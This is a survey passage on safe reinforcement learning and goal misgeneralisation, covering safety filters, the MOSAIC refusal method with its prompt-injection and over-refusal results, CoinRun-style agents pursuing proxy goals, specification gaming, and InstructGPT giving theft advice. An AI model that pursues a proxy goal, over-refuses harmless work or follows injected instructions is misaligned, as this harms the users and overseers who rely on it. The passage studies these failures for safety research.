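A larger margin lets the agent run the candidate more often at first. Before it has tested the candidate, the agent must allow for the worst possible cost. Ignoring small error terms, it first raises $\alpha$ to $\xi/(\xi+2/(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 1, it runs the candidate in one episode out of 21. Later increases are much faster because the agent has evidence that the candidate's recorded cost is right.

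The number of samples it needs from the test task to get within about $\varepsilon$ of the best return is at most of order

$$\frac{C}{\xi^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{5}},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $C$ is the number of reference tasks needed to bring all but a small fraction of new tasks within a distance of $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound. For some distributions of tasks, no algorithm can manage with fewer samples, even if it can try any action in any state at will. Halving the safety margin therefore at least quadruples the bound, and a better algorithm cannot avoid this in the hardest cases.

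The bound also shows when prior training is worthwhile. With $\xi=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the distance is 0.0001. If tasks differ in one parameter with a range of 0.1, about 500 reference tasks cover them. Two such parameters need about 250,000 and three need about 125 million. The best comparable method without a training phase has $S^2A/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $C$. For 100 states and 4 actions, that term is 400,000. The comparison is rough because the bounds omit constants, but the advantage of prior training clearly disappears as tasks vary in more ways.

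"Safe" here again refers to expected cost, and the expectation includes the random choice between policies. Suppose the limit is 1, the safe policy has a cost of 0 and the candidate has a cost of 10. Running the candidate in one episode out of ten satisfies the limit, although the cost in that episode is ten times the limit.

The method also requires one policy that is safe on every task. Keeping a car parked may be such a policy, but one may not exist for the two drifting machines from the discussion of shared controllers, where the same command moves one left and the other right. If the hazard is drifting too far, neither doing nothing nor any fixed correction is safe for both machines.

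The experiment used a 7 by 7 grid with a goal and some red squares that each cost 10 to enter. The limit on discounted cost was 1.5, so a policy could enter a red square at step 4 in up to 23 per cent of episodes. The ten test tasks differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray. When moves rarely go astray, the best route is a shortcut between the red squares, but when they do so more often, it is a detour along the edge. All the methods stayed within the limit. The new method lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the others.

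The goal stayed in the same place throughout, so this experiment tests adaptation to new dynamics but not to a new reward, although the theorem covers both. The theorem requires the test task to come from the training distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour leave tasks from outside that distribution to future work.

### Safety at every update

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single policy too, but adjust it directly. They train a *meta-policy* that satisfies the limit on all tasks and from which a small adjustment gives good results on each. At test time, each update has a closed form:

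$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\propto\exp\!\Big(f(s,a)+\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big[A_r(s,a)-u\,A_c(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The function $f$ gives the meta-policy's own preferences among actions. $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward and cost an action brings than the policy's average action. If an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1, a weight on cost of $u=3$ makes the bracket $-1$, so the action becomes less likely. A larger $\eta$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

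With suitable settings, every policy in the sequence satisfies the limit and earns at least as much reward as the one before. Xu and Zhu call this *anytime safety*. It applies to each updated policy rather than each action, because the limit is on expected cost. A developer must also choose between strict safety and reward. If the meta-policy must meet the limit exactly on every task, the theoretical comparison is only with the best policy that leaves a safety margin. Letting the meta-policy exceed the limit slightly allows a comparison with the true optimum, but the adapted policy may then break the limit by an amount that grows with the variation between tasks.

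Xu and Zhu tested the method on simulated robots that walk, run or avoid collisions. They recorded the average reward and the highest cost on any test task, which is a better measure of safety than an average cost. They also report up to 70 per cent faster training and 50 per cent faster testing than earlier methods. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, however, the guarantee assumes that the agent knows the test task. Their own algorithm has to identify the task from noisy episodes, so it begins cautiously.

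### Giving the limit to the agent as an input

The methods above fix the limit before the user arrives, but a user might want to change it along with the task. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao et al., 2023) makes the threshold an input, so the policy becomes $\pi(a\mid s,\kappa)$. The agent trains with a few thresholds and has to generalise to others without further training. In the kitchen, the share of episodes on the short route should rise steadily with $\kappa$ until it reaches 1 at $\kappa=0.3$, so interpolation is easy. A threshold stricter than any in training requires extrapolation, and this is probably when a user cares most about safety.

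*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues, 2021) lets users describe limits in sentences, which can express new kinds of limit that a threshold can't. One network turns the sentence into a representation of which states are forbidden, and a second network uses that representation to choose actions, so the second doesn't have to process language. The representation can include limits that depend on what has already happened. If the first network misinterprets the sentence, the agent will follow the wrong limit.

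With forward-backward representations, an agent can check a limit without practising the task. If $z_r$ is the task vector computed from the reward and $z_c$ is computed in the same way from the cost, then $F(s,a,z)^\top z_c$ predicts the cost of policy $\pi_z$. The agent can therefore use the task vector $z_r-\lambda z_c$ and raise $\lambda$ until the predicted cost is below the threshold.

In the house with the one-way doors, the user's reward gave the vector (0.2, 0.7), and the robot went to the study. Suppose each step in the study now costs 1 and the limit is 0.5. The cost vector is (0, 1), so the predicted cost of going to the study is 1. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, the robot goes to the kitchen, with a predicted cost of 0. The method depends on accurate predictions, because if $F$ underestimates the time spent near a hazard, the agent may choose the dangerous policy and also predict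 that it meets the limit.

Evidence about violation rates is better for logical instructions. GenZ-LTL treats the "avoid" part of a formula as a constraint, and it rarely broke a rule. In *Safe In-context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and Bozkurt (2025) apply the constrained problem to agents that learn in context, and describe their method as the first to do so.

### Overriding unsafe actions at run time

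A *run-time filter* checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any it classifies as unsafe, as the shield in the diabetes experiments did. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) presents a filter for agents that are still working out their task. It requires safety in every state the agent visits, with high probability, instead of a low average safety penalty.

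Their central point is that the safety of an action depends on what the agent believes. Let $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,b,a)$ be the highest achievable probability of never violating the limit after taking action $a$ in state $s$ with belief $b$ about the task. It satisfies

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,b,a)=g(s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q_{\text{safe}}(s',b',a')\big],$$

where $g(s)$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, and $b'$ is the belief after the next observation.

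In the earlier example, a robot faced two doors, one of which hid a staircase. If the robot considers each door equally likely to hide the staircase, opening either one has a safety value of 0.5, so a filter that requires 0.9 blocks it. Looking through the window has a safety value of 1, because the robot can still decide to stay at the desk afterwards. If each look is right 80 per cent of the time, two looks that agree raise the probability that a door is safe to about 0.94, and the filter then lets the robot open that door.

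A safety value also covers dangers further ahead than a warning about the next step does, so in CoinRun it should already be low before the agent jumps towards the lava.

The equation has more than one solution, since a value of 0 everywhere also satisfies it. Li and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, which is the probability of avoiding a violation when each step has a probability of $1-\gamma_h$ of being the last. Discounting makes the value learnable but gives less weight to distant violations. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, a controller that fails once in a thousand steps scores 0.91 and would pass the filter in the example, even though it is certain to fail eventually.

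In the practical algorithm, one network proposes actions that earn reward and another proposes the safest action. If the estimated safety value of the first action is too low, the agent takes the safest one instead. A third network summarises the history as a Gaussian distribution over task vectors, as in PEARL, and the agent draws one vector from it at each step. The safety estimate uses only that vector, not the whole distribution. Early on, when the distribution is wide, the safety check may therefore treat a guess about the task as certain, which the theory was supposed to prevent.

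Li and colleagues tested their method on a simulated "cheetah" that had to run at a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so it could not safely reach targets in the upper half of the range. They used 100 targets for training and 30 new ones for testing. PEARL often exceeded the limit, and adding a penalty on expected cost reduced the violations, but not to near zero. With the filter, violations were near zero across three training runs, and the agent did about as well as PEARL on low targets. Li and colleagues left out earlier safe meta-learning methods, including Xu and Zhu's, because they could not get them to perform satisfactorily with the same amount of experience.

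These results support using a filter, but they barely test the idea that safety depends on beliefs. The speed limit was the same for every target and the agent could observe its speed, so it did not need to know its task to know that it should slow down.

### A safety check as a separate step

A language-model agent rarely has a numerical cost function, and nobody can list its possible states. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a Microsoft Research method that trains the agent to judge safety in words instead. MOSAIC divides each turn into a plan, an optional safety check and an action. During the check, the agent considers factors such as possible harm, changes to permissions and whether the action can be undone. It can then call a tool, give a final answer or use a refusal tool, which ends the task and records a reason.

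Training used about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. The agent attempted each task four times, and a separate language model compared the attempts in pairs and picked the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt's reward depended mainly on how many comparisons it won. Comparing attempts directly can help distinguish a run that opens a confidential page and then stops from one that refuses at once. A judge that scores the two runs separately may give them similar marks because both end in a refusal.

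The table shows results before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tests used different environments and tools from those used in training. An injected instruction is a command that an attacker has planted in the user's prompt or in a tool's response.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks | 18 → 9 | 9 → 8 | 6 → 9 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74 → 87 | 86 → 89 | 94 → 88 |
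| Harmless tasks refused | 13 → 15 | 13 → 23 | 43 → 19 |
| Injections in the prompt that succeed | 55 → 42 | 46 → 29 | 19 → 28 |
| Injections in tool responses that succeed | 40 → 33 | 46 → 43 | 28 → 39 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 90 → 84 | 44 → 85 | 78 → 91 |

The paper's main claim, a reduction in harm of up to 50 per cent, comes from Qwen2.5 alone. Phi-4 became more useful but less safe on every measure of harm and injection in the table. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as correcting an overcautious model, which is a fair description of the results on harmless tasks. On a separate privacy test, Phi-4 leaked information in 32 per cent of cases, down from 38 per cent, but it also became less helpful.

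The explicit check explains only some of the improvements. Qwen2.5 used it on 72 per cent of turns and Phi-4 on about 30 per cent, but Qwen3 used it on only 0.1 per cent, so Qwen3's gains must come from other effects of the training, such as much shorter reasoning. The check did matter for Qwen2.5, which refused 87 per cent of harmful tasks with the full method but 59 per cent with a plan and a refusal tool and no check. It refused 79 per cent when the judge scored each attempt separately.

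In the tests, some of what the agent learned carried over to new tasks and tools, but the hazards were more familiar than the tasks and tools because the training tasks also included injected instructions. Unlike the methods based on a cost threshold, MOSAIC offers no guarantee, because the model that writes a bad plan also decides whether to check it.

### Does a separate limit make safety easier to generalise?

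Slutzky and colleagues found that the map from tasks to safe behaviour can be much steeper than the map from tasks to behaviour that only completes them. When the forbidden states are known, a separate limit avoids part of this difficulty. In their quadcopter experiment, the forbidden cubes were in the same places for every target, so the map from task to limit was constant, which is the easiest kind to generalise.

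A small change in the task can still change the safe route a lot, however, and the agent still needs a way to find that route. Kim and colleagues' method finds it by solving a new learning problem for each task. A run-time filter has a simpler function, which is to check whether the next action can lead to a collision with a cube. With an accurate model of the physics, it could protect the quadcopter on the way to any target. But if the policy keeps heading for the wrong side of a wall, the filter may leave the quadcopter hovering in front of the wall, safe but unable to finish the task.

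Separation helps less when the right response to a hazard depends on the task. In the one-dimensional control example, the safe controller corrected 1.1 per cent of a deviation under one user's weights and 10 per cent under another's. A list of forbidden states cannot capture this difference, because the worst-case cost that the controller minimises depends on those weights. A developer could set a common limit, such as allowing no gust to push the quadcopter more than a metre off course. But a sharp correction that is harmless when the quadcopter is empty might still shake loose a load.

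For language-model agents, the forbidden actions can change with the task. In AgentBoundary, for example, deleting records could be right or wrong depending on whose they were. The cost function is then $c_\theta$ instead of $c$, and demonstrations of other tasks may not reveal it. The agent has to work out the limit from the same instructions and tool outputs it uses to decide what to do. A check before each action gives it a chance to do this, but its judgement must also generalise to the new task.

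## Wrong goals and incomplete specifications

Limiting an agent's behaviour doesn't ensure that it pursues the right task. It can obey every limit and still pursue a goal, learned in training, that only resembles the intended one. It can also fully satisfy a specification that omits something the user cares about.

### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal misgeneralisation* means acting competently in a new situation but toward a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, the video game Kenton and colleagues had used to test whether agents avoid lava. The agent earned reward only by reaching a coin, which lay at the far right, next to a wall, in every training level. The levels varied in other ways, so the agent became good at getting past enemies and obstacles. When Langosco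 and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

The reward was correct throughout training, but "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training under it may produce goal misgeneralisation. The goal the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn with its network and training algorithm, and running right is simpler than recognising a coin.

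The success rate can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The coin is often on the way to the right-hand end, and the paper suggests that the small difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

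Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. This is an easy remedy if the developer knows which two things coincide in training. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The agent's training was consistent with either colour or shape defining the goal, and a developer might not have noticed the ambiguity.

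An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal only partly coincides with the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where keys open chests and only opening chests earns a reward. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless.

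### Following the wrong guide

An agent may keep pursuing the wrong goal even when it receives evidence that the goal is wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. During training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It received each penalty as an input, but no partner in training had ever been wrong, so it had never needed to check whether its partner was right.

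When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues classify this as a capability failure. They use the term goal misgeneralisation only if the agent has the skills for the intended task in the new situation, for instance because a little extra training would make it succeed. A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

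Running an agent for longer can expose a wrong goal. In one grid world, the agent was rewarded for collecting apples, and monsters attacked it unless it carried a shield. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept giving up apples to collect shields in longer episodes, even after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

The failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of working out sums with two unknown quantities, in which the model first asked for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked, "What's 6?" They acknowledge that they designed many of their demonstrations to show the effect, so these are weak evidence of how common it is.

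### When the goal is an input

The CoinRun agent never received a task specification. Giving the agent its goal as an input should remove the ambiguity, but only if training makes the input matter. Suppose a delivery robot receives the name of a room, $\theta$, and somebody always switches on a lamp in that room first. Write $c(s)$ for the room with the lamp on. Since $c(s)=\theta$ in every training episode, the policies

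$$\pi(a\mid s,\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi(a\mid s,c(s))$$

earn the same reward. When a user later names the study while the lamp is on in the kitchen, the robot may deliver to the kitchen. The robots that ignored their instructions on LIBERO had a similar problem. The developer can break the link by switching on a lamp in a random room. With ten rooms, the lamp then agrees with the instruction only one time in ten.

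A misleading cue can also distract an agent that does pursue its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square named in its prompt. If a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67 per cent of the time.

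This is a bias rather than a replacement goal, since the agent still reached its destination in 98.9 per cent of runs without a door. Only about 3 per cent of its moves in those runs were wrong, and three quarters of those were towards the key. On the grids with two routes, the agent succeeded in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance with about a hundred runs of each. The model had probably learned from text and games that keys are worth having, and the prompt did not fully override this.

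### Training against the largest regret

Ordinary training maximises the average return, so rare situations have little influence on training. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99 per cent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse, which would score 0 if the cheese were always off the mouse's route to the corner.

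Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose minimising *regret* instead, the difference between the best possible return on a level $\ell$ and the return the policy gets there:

$$G(\pi,\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\ell)-V(\pi,\ell),\qquad \min_{\pi}\max_{\ell}G(\pi,\ell).$$

An adversary chooses the levels. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is 1, until the mouse goes to the cheese.

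They prove that the two objectives give different guarantees. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a *proxy* goal, such as going to the corner, require different behaviour. In all other levels, pursuing the proxy is also the best way to pursue the intended goal. If training tolerates a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy that meets the average-return standard pursues the proxy perfectly after training. If the two goals require different behaviour in a share $\beta$ of the levels met in use, and pursuing the proxy can reduce return by more than $C$ in each of these, that policy loses more than $\beta C$. Any policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the mix of levels in use.

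The negative result does not model which policy a network tends to learn, so it shows only that average-return training can go wrong. The positive result assumes that the adversary can find the worst level and that the policy observes the whole level. A looser guarantee holds when the policy observes only part of the level.

In practice, the adversary has to find high-regret levels by sampling. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two methods of doing this with ordinary training in three grid worlds. The simpler method stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. When the cheese was usually in the corner, the mouse learned the right goal under ordinary training only once about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all succeeded with 1 per cent. When a dish usually marked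 the cheese's position, exceptions in 1 per cent of levels were enough for ordinary training too.

In the third world, which used keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The usual way to estimate regret is to subtract the agent's current return on a level from the best return it has ever achieved there. If the agent has never done well on a level, the estimate is close to zero and the adversary does not select the level, even when the true regret is large. With exact regrets, which the experimenters could calculate in these small worlds, ACCEL was robust in all three, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. The adversary can amplify such levels only if they appear or its edits can create them.

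The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels, so someone must already have decided that the goal is the cheese rather than the corner.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Agents often train in several stages, and a goal from one stage may persist after the next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Twelve agents had one goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 had two goals in succession. They then placed each agent in 276 new kinds of environment, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes.

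The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted the more frequent choice in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, whereas colour had more influence with the yellow gem, so a developer cannot assume that the same cue always matters most.

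Brown and Young explain the effects of training with a simple model, in which an object's value is the sum of weights $w$ on its features. Training on a goal with features $\phi$ changes the weights just enough to raise the goal's value to a target $v^*$. If the agent learns all features equally fast, the change is

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{v^*-\phi^\top w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi.$$

Suppose $v^*=2$ and the weights start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 1 each. When the agent is next trained on a black cross, the black cross already has a value of 1 from "cross", so "black" and "cross" gain only 0.5 each. The black cross is now worth 2, but the red cross is worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. According to the model, an agent that reaches one of the two will go to the red cross about 62 per cent of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only the black one.

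The experiments showed the same tendencies. Values from the first stage persisted, a feature shared by both goals became stronger, and the new feature gained less than it would have without the shared one. In the full model, the agent can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, this model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives did. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

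These results come from one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. The agents also had no task specification at test time, so it is still untested whether an instruction would override an older goal.

### Targets that cannot be reached

Some planning agents set their own intermediate goals, using one network to propose future states as targets and another to reach them. Some of the proposed states can be impossible to reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in a grid world where the agent must find a sword and a shield before it meets a monster, and cannot put either down. A target picture that shows the agent without the sword is therefore reachable only until it picks the sword up, and a picture with no agent in it is never reachable.

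In tests, one planning agent proposed targets that could never exist about 3 per cent of the time, and targets it could not reach from its current state about 5 per cent of the time. If each step in a five-step chain had the same 8 per cent risk, about a third of chains would contain at least one impossible step. The planner may make this worse by choosing the targets that look most rewarding, because an impossible short cut can look better than any real route.

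Hindsight relabelling does not teach the agent to recognise such targets, because its substitute goals are states the agent reached. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a separate *evaluator* to predict how many steps the agent will need to reach a target. Like Kaelbling's DG-learning, it adds one step to the estimate from the next state, but it sets the estimate to infinity if the episode ends without reaching the target. Half of the training examples take their targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the planner's proposals. The agent never reaches an impossible target, so the estimate keeps rising until the agent rejects the target.

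Across several planning agents, the evaluator reduced the number of plans that relied on impossible targets and improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) treats blind trust in generated targets as a safety risk as well as a source of poor performance. But the evaluator measures what the agent can reach with its present skill, so it may also reject a possible target that the agent hasn't learned to reach. It also counts only up to 16 steps, so a target 20 steps away looks impossible.

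The same check might warn users when they ask for an unreachable state, but it cannot detect when a reachable state is not what they wanted.

### A stated reward as evidence

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from *specification gaming*, in which the reward is wrong and the agent exploits it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen together, since a developer can state the goal imperfectly and the agent can then generalise badly from it.

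*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses incomplete specifications by treating a stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass and doesn't consider lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may later drive through lava.

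Let $w^*$ be the weights Alice really places on each type of terrain, and $\tilde w$ the weights she writes down. The method assumes that she is likely to choose weights that produce good behaviour on the maps she has in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\!\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ counts how much of each terrain the robot crosses on those maps when it follows $\tilde w$, and a larger $\beta$ means a more careful designer. Alice's maps contain no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero. Her true weight for lava therefore drops out of the formula, and her stated reward gives no information about it. It does give information about grass, because a different weight for grass would have changed the robot's route.

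Suppose each step on dirt gives a reward of −1. The direct route has three steps of dirt and one of lava, and a detour has eight steps of dirt. Alice's reward doesn't specify a value for lava, so the literal robot counts it as 0 and takes the direct route, which totals −3 against −8 for the detour. A robot that uses inverse reward design might consider −20, 0 and +20 equally plausible values for lava, which makes the direct route worth −23, −3 or +17. The average is still −3, so a robot that maximised the average would also drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, so it takes the detour, because −8 is better than −23.

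In simulation, when this robot worked from raw sensor readings, it avoided lava much more often than the literal one, even without a lava detector. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the known types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The designer was also simulated, and a real user's omissions may follow a different pattern. An agent that receives a reward at test time may not know which situations the user had in mind.

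### What caution costs

Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid anything new. If the unfamiliar patch had been treasure worth 20, the robot would still have taken the detour and missed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

One alternative is to penalise side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure a side effect by how much an action changes the agent's ability to do other tasks, compared with doing nothing:

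$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\text{no action})\big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is the value the agent could achieve on the $i$-th other task. Suppose fetching milk by a short route earns 10 but breaks a cup, which lowers the achievable value of making tea from 5 to 0. With $\lambda=1$ the short route is worth 5, and a careful route that earns 8 is better. Nobody has to list cups among the forbidden things to break, and random choices of the other tasks worked surprisingly well in small grid worlds.

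The penalty applies to effects the user asked for as well as to side effects. If the user tells the robot to throw out everything in the fridge, the robot is penalised for doing so because it reduces what it could cook later. A large $\lambda$ may make the robot refuse, and a small one may leave the cup unprotected.

Asking the user avoids some of this guesswork. Alice's robot can ask about lava, then take the detour if the answer is −20 and the direct route otherwise, for an average return of (−8 − 3 + 17)/3 = 2. The question is therefore worth up to 10 to a robot that would otherwise take the detour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the agent question the designer, which in tests with simulated people led to less regret than inferring the reward from the original statement alone.

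Each question takes the user's time, so an agent has to decide which uncertainties matter. It also has to notice that it is uncertain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to consult an expert. The CoinRun agent would need to recognise that a coin in mid-level was unusual, even though the coin's position had never affected its behaviour. Learned question-asking can itself misgeneralise, as Gopher's question about the number 6 shows.

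### Telling the causes apart

An agent's behaviour may not reveal whether it learned the wrong goal from correct feedback or the feedback itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave this question open for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. This would be goal misgeneralisation if training included few harmful requests, because giving informative answers would then have earned good ratings almost everywhere. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer.

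The two explanations call for different remedies. If the goals had coincided in training, the developer would need to add requests for which an informative answer is harmful, and rate the answers correctly. If the raters had preferred harmful answers, adding more requests rated in the same way would reinforce the problem. An investigator would need the training ratings as well as a record of what the model did to decide between the two explanations.
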